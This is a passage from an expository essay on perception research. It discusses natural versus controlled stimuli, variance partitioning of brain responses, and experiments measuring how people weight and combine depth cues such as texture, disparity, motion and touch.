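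Felsen and Dan concluded the same year that researchers need to know both what natural stimuli are like and how neurons respond to them. The main reason is that neurons are nonlinear. If a neuron just added up its inputs, gratings would be enough, because any image is a sum of gratings and the response to the image would be the sum of the responses to each. But gain control makes a neuron's response to one grating depend on which others are present. To measure all such interactions among a thousand gratings, an experimenter would have to test 499,500 pairs, then groups of three or more. Researchers can use natural images to decide which of these combinations matter to the animal.

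A model of a retinal cell can fail quickly outside the conditions of its experiment. In *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, Carandini, Demb and colleagues describe a cell in a guinea pig's retina that responded to a spot of light flickering at random. They modelled the cell with a filter fitted to its responses, followed by a fixed curve that converts the filter's output into a firing rate. On a new stretch of flicker, the model explained 81 per cent of the variance. But the fit holds for only one contrast. At a higher contrast, the cell becomes less sensitive and sums light over a shorter time, so the model needs a different filter. In a film of a natural scene, the contrast changes constantly, and experiments disagreed about whether the filter takes a tenth of a second or several seconds to adjust.

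That is a strong reason to test models on natural stimuli, but a weaker reason to begin with them, since physiologists used artificial stimuli to discover the effect of contrast.

### From the visual cortex to the whole brain

Nastase and colleagues extend Brunswik's argument to cognitive neuroscience. They picture every combination of features as a point in a space with many dimensions, where the combinations that occur in life occupy a small, curved region. When experimenters hold some features constant and vary others independently, they may unintentionally create combinations outside that region.

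One of their examples is working memory. In a common laboratory task, a person sees an item, waits, and then says whether a second item matches it. The wait separates holding information from perceiving it and deciding about it. When someone reads a story, however, they have to combine each new word with everything that came before, and regions throughout the brain hold and process information at the same time. A researcher who knew only the laboratory task might look for a separate memory system because the task separates memory from perception and decision-making.

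They also argue from machine learning. A network that learns faces from photographs with every sort of lighting, expression and angle can match human performance, but the same network trained on a small controlled set would fail badly on ordinary photographs. This is good evidence that a system needs varied natural input to learn a natural task. It doesn't follow that scientists need such input to discover how the system works, as Goncalves and Welchman's use of anticorrelated stereograms shows.

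Nastase and colleagues want to keep controlled experiments but draw the hypotheses from natural behaviour. For instance, to separate the brain's responses to the sound and the meaning of words, a traditional experimenter would use lists of words and nonwords. Nastase and colleagues would instead play people natural speech and compare a model based on articulation with one based on meaning.

Strict control can also make findings harder to reproduce. *Challenging Paradigms Through Ecological Neuroscience* cites the argument that extreme control can create conditions so specific that other researchers can't replicate the result. For example, if an effect depends on the exact grey of the background, a laboratory that always uses that grey will keep finding the effect without learning why other laboratories don't.

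### When three explanations predict the same response

With natural stimuli, a model based on the wrong feature can still predict the brain's response well, which is the problem conflict stimuli are meant to solve.

In *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models of BOLD responses in scene-selective visual areas* (2015), Mark Lescroart, Dustin Stansbury and Jack Gallant compared three hypotheses about brain regions that respond strongly to pictures of places. Earlier studies had suggested that these regions represent the pattern of coarse and fine stripes in the image (its Fourier power), the distance to the things in it, or the kinds of object it contains. The researchers used functional MRI to record brain activity while people viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. For each small volume of brain, they fitted one model per hypothesis, then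 tested its predictions on photographs they had not used for fitting.

All three models predicted the responses, and most of the variance they explained was shared. A beach has a distant horizon, broad horizontal bands, and sand and water, while a kitchen has near surfaces, many sharp edges, and cupboards. A region sensitive only to distance would respond differently to the two scenes, and so would a region sensitive only to edges or only to objects. The researchers concluded that there was no good basis for preferring any of the three hypotheses.

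They reached this conclusion by variance partitioning. With invented figures, suppose a distance model explains 30 per cent of the variance, an object model 28 per cent, and a model containing both 33 per cent. Distance then uniquely explains 33 − 28 = 5 per cent and objects 33 − 30 = 3 per cent, while the remaining 25 per cent is shared.

Variance partitioning can show that a hypothesis is incomplete. If distance reliably explains 5 per cent of the variance beyond what objects explain, the object model as it stands is missing something. But the method can't assign the shared 25 per cent to either hypothesis, and that is most of the variance the models explain here. The unique shares can also mislead. Suppose a region responds only to distance, but people's ratings of distance are imprecise. Because object categories are related to true distance, they will predict part of the response that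 the ratings miss, and the analysis will wrongly attribute that part to objects.

More data help up to a point. In a regression with two features that correlate 0.9, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the experimenter needs roughly five times as many photographs to get the same precision. More photographs won't help if the features are perfectly correlated or poorly measured.

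Researchers can also look for unusual photographs in which features that usually occur together do not, such as a close-up of a striped blanket that has the same broad bands as a beach. These are natural stimuli in that they show real things, but they are not a representative sample, because the experimenter has picked them for being rare. Brunswik warned against this kind of stimulus, which he compared to a bearded lady "at the fringes of reality". So the most direct way to separate correlated features sacrifices some of the representativeness that was the reason for using natural stimuli.

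Nastase and colleagues concede that natural sampling leaves variables correlated and provides few examples of rare events. They compare it to observational research and suggest borrowing its methods. They reply to critics that experimenters who make the variables independent must, in turn, show that their results hold where the variables are correlated.

### Which surroundings count

Representative sampling also needs a population to sample from, and Brunswik conceded that his 1944 study had not precisely defined one. The choice of population matters because a cue's ecological validity can vary between settings. Inside a small room most things are at similar distances, so the size of an object's image is a good guide to its physical size. Image size is a worse guide outdoors, where a distant lorry may produce a smaller image than a nearby cup. A study that pooled measurements from the two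 settings would report a validity that was inaccurate for each.

The phrase "real world" hides the choice of which setting to study. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, point out that researchers now use "ecological validity" and "representative design" differently from Brunswik. An experiment is now called ecologically valid if it resembles everyday life, whereas in Brunswik's sense only a cue can have ecological validity. In a longer article that year, *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, they object that calls for more ecological validity seldom explain what it is or how to achieve it. They recommend that researchers name the particular context they want to understand. A film watched in a brain scanner is more like life than a grating in some respects, but the viewer has to lie still and can't reach for the objects shown or look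 behind them.

Vision scientists can make the choice explicit by measuring the surroundings. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2016 symposium, Wendy Adams described a public collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. Each scene has a laser scan of distances in nearly every direction, a panoramic photograph and a set of stereo pairs. The scans record where the surfaces are, so researchers can calculate how well a cue predicts slant or depth in these scenes. Adams listed choosing the places to record as one of the project's challenges, and others can inspect and criticise that choice. The scans don't record what people would have looked at, which Brunswik's student decided for herself.

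*Beyond the Lab*, published in March 2026, goes further in defending research outside the laboratory. It accepts that controlled experiments are precise and can establish causes, but argues that isolating variables can obscure how thinking depends on its physical, social, cultural and developmental context. This is a good reason not to treat photographs as a substitute for real-life settings. It also makes the sampling problem harder, because each added kind of context brings more variables that occur together and more ways to define the population.

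However, experimenters don't have to reproduce a whole situation. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* points out that researchers already manipulate context in tightly controlled experiments. They can, for example, place the same blurred shape in a kitchen and in a street and compare what people see. Such an experiment keeps the part of ordinary life that the hypothesis is about and controls the rest.

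Whether a cue conflict counts as unnatural depends on which surroundings are considered. On a tiled floor, texture and disparity will rarely conflict by six degrees. They may do so more often on a beach where waves have sorted the pebbles by size, because the change in pebble size looks like a change in distance.

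## The case for small departures from natural viewing

Cues often disagree slightly in ordinary scenes, as on a beach where the pebbles are sorted by size. An experimenter who adds a few more degrees of disagreement may learn which cues people use without showing them anything unlike what they normally see. In 1995 Landy and colleagues based a model of depth perception on this idea, along with a method for measuring the weights of cues.

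### Modified weak fusion

Landy and colleagues' model, modified weak fusion, lies between two extremes. In weak fusion, the visual system estimates depth from each cue separately and averages the estimates. In strong fusion, cues can interact in any way, and there may be no separate estimate from texture for an experimenter to measure. Landy and colleagues object that strong fusion without further limits is compatible with any result. But plain averaging doesn't work either, because the cues provide different kinds of information. Modified weak fusion therefore averages the estimates and allows only the interactions needed for averaging.

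"Promotion" brings the cues to common units, for example by supplying the viewing distance needed to convert disparity into depth. An object's calculated depth grows roughly with the square of that distance, while its calculated width grows in proportion to it. Suppose a round cylinder stands 200 cm away and the viewer takes it to be 100 cm away. Its calculated width is half the true width and its calculated depth is a quarter of the true depth, so it should look flattened. If the cylinder rotates, the movement of its surface also indicates its shape, and here a wrong distance makes the cylinder look smaller without flattening it. The two cues indicate the same shape only at the correct distance, so comparing them can supply the distance needed to interpret disparity.

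Johnston, Cumming and Landy (1994), in *Integration of Stereopsis and Motion Shape Cues*, found what this account predicts. With disparity alone, people saw too little depth in cylinders two metres away, but they judged the shape correctly when the cylinders also rotated. When the researchers made disparity and motion indicate different depths, a weighted average of the two described the judgements, provided that observers scaled the disparities by the correct distance. The results also show that removing cues is a departure from natural viewing, since isolating disparity changed what people saw.

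The weight of each cue in the model depends on the cue's reliability and can differ from one part of a scene to another. When someone closes one eye, disparity disappears, but the world does not look flat because the other cues get more weight. The visual system needs evidence about how reliable each cue is to set these weights. For example, signals from the balance organs indicate how fast the head is moving, which helps determine how much to trust depth cues from the viewer's own movement.

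### When one cue departs from the rest

Averaging works badly when one estimate is far from the others. In *Psychophysical estimation of the human depth combination rule*, Landy, Maloney and Young imagine five cues that place an object two metres away and a sixth that places it twenty metres away. If all six have equal weight, the average is (5 × 2 + 20)/6 = 5 metres, which matches none of the cues. Under robust combination, the sixth cue loses its weight and the estimate stays near two metres.

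An influence curve shows this behaviour by plotting how far one cue moves the percept against the discrepancy between that cue and the rest. This influence equals the cue's weight multiplied by the discrepancy. For small discrepancies the weight is constant, so the curve is a straight line. Beyond the range found in normal scenes the weight falls, so the curve flattens and eventually drops towards zero. The influence can keep growing after the weight begins to fall. If texture has a weight of 0.2 at a discrepancy of 3 degrees and 0.1 at 10 degrees, its influence rises from 0.6 degrees to 1 degree although its weight has halved.

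Landy and colleagues compare robust combination to a "reality check". If the cues disagree by an amount typical of natural scenes, the viewer averages them. If they disagree by more, the viewer has to do something else, such as rely on one cue or look for more information. The researchers accept experiments outside the "normal operating region", but they want the results interpreted with caution.

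The warning applies to many older experiments. Researchers put cues in strong conflict, found that one seemed to override the other, and concluded that vision does not average cues. Landy and colleagues reply that such conflicts may have failed the reality check. If so, the results reveal little about how people combine cues that roughly agree. In one type of display, disparity indicates a flat figure while motion indicates a solid wire object turning in depth. When the researchers showed similar displays to a large number of people, many said they could see both the flatness and the depth, so it is unclear what it would mean for one cue to override the other.

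Colour research offers a precedent for keeping changes small. A large change in colour alters the eye's state of adaptation, and so alters the mechanism the experimenter is trying to measure. Landy and colleagues argue that a large cue conflict can likewise change the weights given to the cues. Keeping changes small partly answers Felsen and Dan's worry that control changes the system, since a small enough shift should leave the system nearly unchanged.

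### Measuring a weight with small shifts

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much weight a person gives to texture when judging a surface slanted at 40 degrees. The experimenter leaves disparity at 40 degrees and shifts texture to 43. As in the experiment by Hillis and colleagues, the match is the consistent surface that looks equally slanted. If the weights w_T for texture and w_D for disparity add up to 1, the match m is

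m = w_T × 43 + w_D × 40 = 40 + 3w_T.

If the match falls at 40.6 degrees, texture has a weight of 0.6/3 = 0.2.

The experimenter then repeats the measurement with other shifts. If the weight is constant at 0.2, texture at 37, 38.5 and 41.5 degrees should produce matches at 39.4, 39.7 and 40.3 degrees. These matches form a straight line when plotted against the shift, and the slope of the line is the weight. If the measured matches form a curve, the weight depends on the size of the conflict.

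Small shifts make the measurement less precise. If the match is uncertain by 0.3 degrees, a shift of 3 degrees leaves the weight uncertain by 0.1, which is half the weight in this example. A shift of 10 degrees would reduce the uncertainty to 0.03. Experimenters therefore have to choose between staying close to natural viewing and measuring the weight precisely, unless they can run many more trials.

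Young, Landy and Maloney (1993), in *A perturbation analysis of depth perception from combinations of texture and motion*, used the method to test whether people average texture and motion cues and whether they give more weight to the more reliable cue. The displays showed something like the front half of a stretched tin can, covered in dark spots and rocking back and forth. To make the two cues indicate different depths, the computer first carved the shape out of an imaginary white block packed with black balls. The cut balls became spots whose shapes indicated one depth. The computer then stretched or squashed the spotted surface to a second depth and rocked it, so the spots' motion indicated the second depth.

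In one set of measurements, motion always indicated a depth of 6.6 cm, while texture indicated depths from 4.4 to 8.8 cm. The matches fell on a straight line with a slope of 0.46, so changing the texture depth by 2.2 cm moved the perceived depth by about 1 cm. When Young and colleagues added noise to one cue, the weights shifted towards the other.

The earlier experiments in *Psychophysical estimation* used the same kind of display with one observer, Young himself. Landy and colleagues measured a texture weight of 0.62, which fell to 0.41 and then 0.18 as they made the spots' shapes more irregular. Young's judgements did not become more scattered as the conflict grew. They would have if he had used texture on some trials and motion on others. The displays varied at random in speed and in how far they rocked, which made it harder for him to judge by the spots' speed instead of by depth.

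In some noisy displays the two weights added up to clearly less than 1. Suppose a 1 cm shift in texture moves the match by 0.2 cm and a 1 cm shift in motion moves it by 0.5 cm. The missing 0.3 may be the weight of cues that nobody shifted, such as the flatness of the screen. Noise in the texture or motion gives those other cues more weight in the conflict stimulus than in the noise-free surface beside it, so their effects no longer cancel.

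### What a straight line can show

A straight line is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems, because almost any smooth rule looks straight over a short enough range. Suppose the visual system multiplied the two slants and took the square root instead of averaging them. For slants of 40 and 43 degrees, the two rules give 41.47 and 41.50, which no realistic experiment could tell apart. For slants of 20 and 60 degrees, they give 34.6 and 40. Distinguishing the rules therefore requires large conflicts, which Landy and colleagues treat with caution.

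The slope is still useful even if people don't average the cues. It measures how much the percept changes when texture changes slightly in an otherwise consistent scene, which is much of what researchers mean when they ask how much people rely on texture. But it doesn't show how the visual system combines the cues.

Small shifts do not guarantee a straight line either. In *Combining multiple cues for texture edge localization*, Landy applied the method to the edge between two fields of short lines. A change in contrast and a change in the lines' orientation both marked the edge, and he moved one relative to the other. The shifts had to be small because observers would otherwise see two edges, and there would be no single edge to locate. Landy was the only observer, and his matches fell on a line in two of the three conditions. In the third, which had the clearest edges, they departed significantly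 from a line, although the shifts were no larger than about a fifth of a degree of visual angle.

### Ideal observers built from natural images

Johannes Burge and his colleagues also combine natural and artificial stimuli, but they first work out the best way to perform a task on natural images, then test people on both kinds of stimuli. An ideal observer is a calculation that performs a task as well as the available information allows, and Jaini and Burge (2017) describe how to build one in *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response*. Researchers start with many natural image patches for which they know the right answer, such as how fast the image is moving. A computer passes each patch through a few filters, adds noise, makes the best possible estimate from the filters' outputs and scores the error. It then adjusts the filters to reduce the average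 error, and repeats these steps until the error stops falling. The results generalise if the patches are representative, so researchers using this method still face Brunswik's problem of choosing a population to sample.

In *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance*, Burge and Geisler (2015) made films by sliding patches of photographs behind an opening one degree wide. The ideal observer's input included the blur of the eye's lens and the slow response of its light receptors. Three people, two of them the researchers, judged which of two films moved faster and never saw the same film twice. Their sensitivity was between 50 and 64 per cent of the ideal observer's. When Burge and Geisler scaled down the ideal observer's sensitivity by one fixed factor for each person, it accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variance in that person's sensitivity across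 all speeds.

Burge and Geisler then switched to drifting gratings. The ideal observer's thresholds fell by about 30 per cent because every grating has the same stripe width. Natural patches differ in their mix of coarse and fine detail, which makes their speed harder to estimate. Human thresholds fell by almost exactly as much. Burge and Geisler had already fixed the scaling in the experiment with natural films, so they had no parameter left to adjust.

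This result supports the use of artificial stimuli, but for a different reason than Landy and colleagues'. A grating is very unlike a natural scene, and it was informative because a model derived from natural images predicted how people would respond to it. However, the natural films were also simplified. Burge and Geisler averaged each frame from top to bottom, which made the films look something like a blurred barcode sliding sideways. They also gave all the films the same contrast and left out objects passing in front of one another.

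### Rendered scenes

Physically accurate computer graphics offer another way to stay near natural viewing. Brightening one patch of an image and leaving its surroundings alone may not match any plausible change in a real scene. In a rendered scene, the experimenter can change the lamp instead, and the computer recalculates the shading, shadows and reflections. At the Vision Sciences Society's 2016 symposium, David Brainard said that this ability to manipulate objects and lighting, not just images, was particularly interesting. He also proposed adding the complexities of natural scenes one at a time to find out which of them affect the colours people see. Experiments with spots of light can't answer that question, and scenes made of real objects are hard to vary so systematically.

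Roland Fleming, who called himself a "reluctant photorealist", saw realistic simulation as a step towards simpler stimuli. A simulation of honey looks runny and also records the liquid's exact shape and motion, so a researcher can look for the features that create that impression. Fleming hoped this would eventually lead to stimuli as simple as gratings that still make a material look runny or translucent.

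Accurate rendering keeps cues consistent, which limits what experimenters can learn about each one. If they tilt a rendered floor, texture and disparity change together, as they do on a real floor. To separate the two cues, they have to give the floor an uneven pattern or depart from accurate physics, and then decide how large a conflict to allow. Accurate rendering also can't show whether a scene is typical, since a computer can render a kitchen and a room nobody would ever enter equally accurately.

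### Deciding what counts as near

One possible way to judge whether a conflict between cues is small is to compare it with the disagreement that noise alone produces. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 4 degrees for estimates from texture and 2 degrees for estimates from disparity. If their errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of √(16 + 4), or about 4.5 degrees, even when the cues are consistent. The estimates will differ by at least 3 degrees on about half of all views, and by at least 10 degrees on about one view in forty. By this standard, a 3-degree conflict is small. But for someone whose estimates from each cue have a standard deviation of 1 degree, noise alone would produce a difference of at least 3 degrees on only about one view in thirty. The same stimulus can therefore be close to natural viewing for one person and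 far from it for another. It can also become closer when the surface moves away, because disparity is then less reliable.

Landy and colleagues use a different standard, the discrepancies typical of natural scenes, but give no figures for them. In Young's displays, the depth indicated by texture differed from the depth indicated by motion by up to a third of the latter. By that standard, the largest of these differences are small only if texture and motion often disagree that much on real objects.

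Without such measurements, researchers could call a conflict small if the line is straight and large if it bends, and no result could count against the model. The 1995 article leaves some room for this. It predicts averaging when conflicts are small, but allows that averaging may continue when they are large if the cues are unreliable enough. When an earlier study found a linear rule even under strong conflict, Landy and colleagues called the result surprising and suggested that the displays may have contained too few cues. However, they also proposed a test that the model could fail. The model does not predict which of two cues should lose weight, but with three or more, it predicts that a cue will lose weight if it departs far enough from the others.

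A stimulus can also be close to natural viewing in one respect and far from it in another. Landy and colleagues recommend realistic-looking displays with several cues, yet Young judged spotted cylinders with one eye, through an opening that hid their edges. In *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, White and Burge (2025) could not make their displays natural in every respect. They took small stereo patches from photographs of real scenes at many distances and showed them all at one metre, where the same pair of images indicates a different depth structure. Correcting the depth would have meant distorting the images, so they chose to keep the images natural.

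The researchers also made flattened copies by showing both eyes the same picture, which let them separate the effects of depth variation from those of the light and dark pattern. Variation in depth within a patch made participants worse at judging which of two patches was nearer, largely by causing errors that they repeated when they saw the same patches again. The flattened copies, which are less natural than the originals, removed this effect and so helped identify its source.

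Ideal observers can help show which similarities to natural scenes matter for a given task. Burge and Geisler replaced the photographs in their films with random noise that had the same average mix of coarse and fine detail. The noise contained no recognisable objects or surfaces, but it made only a modest difference to the ideal observer's filters and performance. Training the ideal observer on gratings and testing it on natural films made a larger difference. Noise with the right mix of detail may therefore be closer to a natural scene than a grating is for judging speed, although Burge and Geisler made this comparison for the ideal observer but not for people.

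## Do small conflicts leave human perception in its normal mode?

Landy and colleagues expect people to combine slightly conflicting cues the same way they combine cues that agree. Felsen and Dan worry that controlled displays change the system under study, and Brunswik allowed that observers may pick up new habits during an experiment. Researchers can't settle this by measuring how much weight people give each cue on ordinary surfaces, because the cues there agree. But they can use weights measured under conflict to predict how much people's judgements scatter when the cues agree, and compare that prediction with the scatter they measure.

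The averaging formulas together imply that

σ² = w_D σ_D²,

where σ² is the variance with both cues, w_D the weight of disparity and σ_D² the variance with disparity alone. If disparity has a weight of 0.8 under conflict and a standard deviation of 2 degrees on its own, judgements of a consistent surface should have a variance of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, or a standard deviation of 1.8 degrees. If the conflict had made the observer abandon texture, the measured weight of disparity would have been 1, and the formula would wrongly predict a standard deviation of 2.

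### Height by sight and touch, slant by texture and disparity

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002), four people judged the height of a ridge. They saw it in a stereoscopic display, felt it between finger and thumb through devices that pushed back, or did both. The ridge was about 55 mm high, and in the conflict trials its seen and felt heights differed by 3 or 6 mm, which is less than one JND. Ernst and Banks also made vision less reliable by scattering the display's dots in depth.

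As the visual noise increased, the judgements moved from the seen height towards the felt height, much as predicted from the thresholds for each sense alone. This contradicted the widespread belief among psychologists that vision dominates touch when the two disagree.

The evidence on precision is weaker. Scarfe replotted the thresholds and found that at three of the four noise levels, people did no better with both senses than with the more reliable one. Averaging predicts almost no gain at those levels, because the two senses differed so much in reliability. Averaging and reliance on the better sense made clearly different predictions only at the remaining level, where vision and touch were nearly equally reliable. The threshold with both senses was lower there, but the article gave no statistical test of the difference and did not explain its error bars.

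Hillis and colleagues also tested four observers, two of them at three viewing distances between 19 and 172 cm. They didn't need to add noise, because the reliability of each cue changes with the viewing conditions. Texture thresholds, for example, averaged about 8 degrees for a surface that faced the observer and 1.5 degrees for one slanted at 70 degrees. When the cues conflicted by up to 10 degrees, disparity had less influence as the distance or slant increased, and most matches fell close to the predictions. Thresholds were consistently lower with both cues than with either alone.

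The computer picked the slant at random before each trial, so observers must have set the weights anew from each display, which was visible for a second and a half. That makes it less likely that they had adopted a special strategy for the laboratory.

One exception was an observer whose thresholds with both cues were lower than the theory allows. Hillis and colleagues suspect a flaw in the displays that were supposed to isolate disparity. The evenly scattered dots in those displays indicated a surface facing the observer, and if she gave that cue some weight, the measurements would have understated how reliable disparity was. Another observer saw double when a steep surface was very close, and in those cases relied on disparity less than predicted. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

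### Precision with and without a conflict

The formula for the combined variance includes the variance of each cue but not the slants the cues indicate. Judgements should therefore vary no more when the cues differ by 15 degrees than when they agree. Muller, Brenner and Smeets (2009) tested this prediction directly in *Testing a counter-intuitive prediction of optimal cue combination*, without displays that isolate a single cue.

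They could not simply compare one conflict surface with one consistent surface, because the reliability of each cue depends on the slant. Instead they used slants of 50 and 65 degrees in all four combinations. Let r(50,65) be the reliability of judgements when the monocular cue (the shapes and arrangement of discs on the surface) indicates 50 degrees and disparity indicates 65. Since reliabilities add, averaging predicts

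r(50,65) + r(65,50) = r(50,50) + r(65,65).

The two conflict surfaces together contain the same four single-cue reliabilities as the two consistent surfaces. As an example with invented figures, the monocular cue might have a reliability of 0.05 at 50 degrees and 0.15 at 65 degrees, and disparity 0.20 and 0.25. The conflict surfaces would then have reliabilities of 0.30 (0.05 + 0.25) and 0.35 (0.15 + 0.20), and the consistent surfaces 0.25 (0.05 + 0.20) and 0.40 (0.15 + 0.25), so each pair would total 0.65.

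Twelve observers saw two surfaces side by side. Only four discs were visible on each surface at any moment, and each disc lasted a tenth of a second, so nobody could follow a disc as it changed shape. The observers used a mouse to tilt the right-hand surface, whose cues always agreed, until it matched the one on the left. They did this 40 times for each combination. Muller and colleagues then estimated how much of the scatter in the settings came from the right-hand surface and subtracted it. They left out one observer whose variances were about three times as high as everyone else's, and another whose settings often departed from a bell curve.

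For the remaining ten, precision was about the same with and without a conflict (p = 0.95). The settings also formed a single cluster between the two slants, so people weren't ignoring one cue. They weren't switching between cues either. Following disparity on four fifths of the trials and the monocular cue on the rest would have added 0.8 × 0.2 × 15² = 36 square degrees to the variance of the settings, but that variance averaged only about 10.

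Yet every observer took longer over the conflict surfaces, so the conflict did affect them. They may have looked longer to make up for each glance being less precise. To test this, Muller and colleagues showed the same ten people the surfaces for only 1.5 seconds and asked which was more slanted. Judgements became more variable in every condition, which suggests that people were using all the time they had. But there was still no difference between conflict and consistent surfaces (p = 0.96). Muller and colleagues concluded that observers had probably hesitated because no setting of the adjustable surface made it look exactly like the conflict surface.

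The equal precision suggests that people keep averaging cues even when a conflict is large enough to affect them. The delay shows that they still responded to a conflict surface slightly differently than to an ordinary one. The delay matters little to an experimenter measuring the weights, but it would mislead one studying how quickly people judge slant.

Precision is also an insensitive test of whether the weights stay the same. In the earlier example, reducing the weight of disparity from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the standard deviation only from 1.79 to 1.84 degrees. Observers could change their weights that much under conflict without any measurable loss of precision. In the experiment, precision alone did not even establish that observers used both cues. They were more precise than they would have been with only their better cue, but the difference was not statistically significant.

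### Conflicts that people cannot detect

If people can't tell a conflict surface from a consistent one, the conflict probably hasn't changed the way they perceive it. With weights of 0.2 for texture and 0.8 for disparity, a surface with a texture slant of 38 degrees and a disparity slant of 28 should look slanted at 0.2 × 38 + 0.8 × 28 = 30 degrees. If the visual system keeps only this average, the surface will look the same as a consistent one at 30 degrees, even though someone who saw the texture alone could usually tell 38 degrees from 30.

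*Combining Sensory Information* (Hillis, Ernst and colleagues, 2002) tested whether people lose information from individual cues when they combine them. Participants had to pick the odd one out of three stimuli. When texture and disparity conflicted, they lost information that either cue alone would have given them, and could not tell some conflict surfaces from consistent ones. When vision and touch conflicted, they kept the separate estimates and could use them to detect the difference.

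For cues within vision, this is good evidence that small conflicts are harmless, since people generally miss even 10-degree conflicts. The evidence doesn't carry over to vision and touch, where the brain retains the information it would need to notice a conflict. The ridge experiment is safer because its differences of 3 and 6 mm were small compared with the noise in the estimates.

People can also miss large conflicts. In *Combining cues to judge distance and direction in an immersive virtual reality*, Scarfe and Glennerster (2021) had nine people walk through a virtual room. While the display was briefly blank, the room grew or shrank around a point between the walker's eyes. The view from that point stayed the same, but a walk of 1.8 metres now crossed a different fraction of the room. Nobody reported noticing, although people can miss dramatic changes of this kind.

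People's sensitivity to each type of information predicted how they judged an object's direction when both types varied, as averaging requires. But no single position for the object would have explained both their direction and distance judgements. So averaging can describe each task well even if people have no single consistent representation of the scene. A weight measured in one task may therefore not apply to another, even with the same room and cues.

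### Rival rules and hidden biases

Small conflicts make it harder to distinguish averaging from the alternatives. Scarfe simulated experiments that compared averaging with reliance on the better cue. When the conflict was 3 mm and one cue was at least three times as variable as the other, the experiments detected a difference about as rarely as they did with no conflict, when there was no difference to detect. With a conflict of 6 mm, they detected a difference much more often, provided that the cues were closer in reliability. Experimenters who keep conflicts small to avoid disturbing perception therefore need many more trials to test the theory.

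Many papers instead report how well the predicted weights or thresholds correlate with the measured ones. Scarfe found that this is weak evidence too, because the results of simulated observers who used only the better cue often correlated with the averaging predictions as strongly as those of observers who averaged the cues.

*Learning new perceptual skills* (Scheller, Aston and colleagues, March 2026) shows how far weights and precision can diverge. In the experiment, 78 people judged whether a square was nearer or farther the second time it appeared. Disparity and size indicated its distance, and the participants also spent 336 trials learning that the pitch of a tone indicated distance.

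With disparity and size, the group was about as precise as averaging predicts. The researchers then used a small conflict to measure the weights before and after adding noise to disparity, and 56 of 60 people shifted weight towards size. With disparity and pitch, 50 of 55 people shifted weight towards pitch. Both shifts were about as large as predicted. But the group was no more precise with disparity and pitch together than with the better of the two alone.

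People could produce this result by using disparity on some trials and pitch on others, and choosing disparity less often once it became noisy. The measured weight would then be accurate as an average across trials but wouldn't describe how people used the cues on any single trial.

Even with disparity and size, 18 of 70 people gained nothing from using both cues, and the size of people's weight changes did not predict the size of their gains. But the typical participant's worse cue had 1.57 times the standard deviation of the better one, so perfect averaging would have reduced the standard deviation by only 16 per cent compared with the better cue alone. Measurement error could easily hide a gain that small. When Scheller and colleagues repeated the test in another session, each person's gain was only modestly consistent between sessions.

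Scarfe's other objection concerns bias. Suppose an experimenter shifts cue B by Δ and leaves cue A alone, but the observer's estimates from A are wrong by a constant amount β. The two effects on the percept, w_Aβ and w_BΔ, cancel out when

β = −Δσ_A²/σ_B².

In the running example, an experimenter who adds 3 degrees to the texture slant would see no effect if estimates from disparity were biased by −3 × 4/16 = −0.75 degrees. Hiding the same 3-degree shift in disparity would take a bias of −3 × 16/4 = −12 degrees in estimates from texture. So a small bias in the more reliable cue can hide a shift in the less reliable one.

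However, this problem disappears if the comparison stimulus shares the bias. If both cues in the conflict stimulus start at slant S, and the comparison is a consistent surface at slant m, the two surfaces look equally slanted when

m + w_Aβ = S + w_Aβ + w_BΔ.

The bias drops out, leaving m = S + w_BΔ. This is exact only if the two surfaces have the same bias and the same weights. In the experiment by Hillis and colleagues, the comparison surface contained both cues at nearly the same slant, so these conditions were roughly met. They fail if the experimenter adds noise to only one of the surfaces, as Young and colleagues did in some of their displays. They also fail if the bias grows with slant, though the error may be small. If people underestimate every disparity slant by 10 per cent, the measured weight of texture in the example is 0.22 instead of 0.20.

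Using several shifts also makes a constant bias easy to detect. The bias moves every match by the same amount, so it changes the height of the line relating matches to shifts but not its slope, which is the weight. Scarfe's formula is therefore a serious objection to studies that use a single shift and ask how slanted a surface looks in absolute terms, but a much weaker one to studies that compare two similar surfaces over a range of shifts.

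### The same predictions without reliability

Kemp, Cesanek and Domini (2023), in *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues*, argue that the visual system does not keep track of reliability at all. In their theory, each cue produces a signal proportional to the true depth z, with a slope k that they call cue strength. A regular pattern has a high cue strength and an irregular one a low cue strength. The same display produces almost exactly the same signal every time. The signals combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle:

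perceived depth = √((k_T z)² + (k_D z)²).

With strengths of 0.6 for texture and 0.8 for disparity, the combined strength is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.

On this account, judgements vary because of the task; for example, people may misremember the first of two surfaces while looking at the second. The JND is the difference in depth needed to overcome this task noise, so it equals the noise divided by the cue strength. If the noise is 1.2 mm, the JNDs are 2 mm for texture, 1.5 mm for disparity and 1.2 mm for both cues together. The averaging formulas also give 1.2 mm for both cues when the single-cue JNDs are 2 mm and 1.5 mm.

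A small conflict can't distinguish the theories either. In Kemp and colleagues' theory, shifting the texture depth slightly moves the match by k_T²/(k_T² + k_D²), or 0.36, of the shift. The reliabilities calculated from the two JNDs also predict a texture weight of 0.36. The weight reflects how strongly the percept responds to each cue in Kemp and colleagues' theory, and how much the estimates scatter in the other.

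The theories predict different amounts of perceived depth. Eleven participants, three of whom were the researchers, looked at corrugated surfaces and adjusted a wavy line until its amplitude matched the depth of the ripples. Surfaces with both cues looked deeper than surfaces with only one, whereas an average of the two single-cue estimates would lie between them. The triangle rule predicted the combined depth well with no fitted parameters. The settings also varied no less with both cues than with one, although noise in adjusting the line could have hidden an improvement in precision.

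When eight of these participants compared the depths of two surfaces, the two theories predicted the JNDs about equally well. So the gain in precision, which Scarfe regards as the essential prediction of averaging, does not rule out the rival theory. Whichever theory is right, the measured weight still correctly describes how much a small change in texture affects the percept.

### Conflicts that nobody intended

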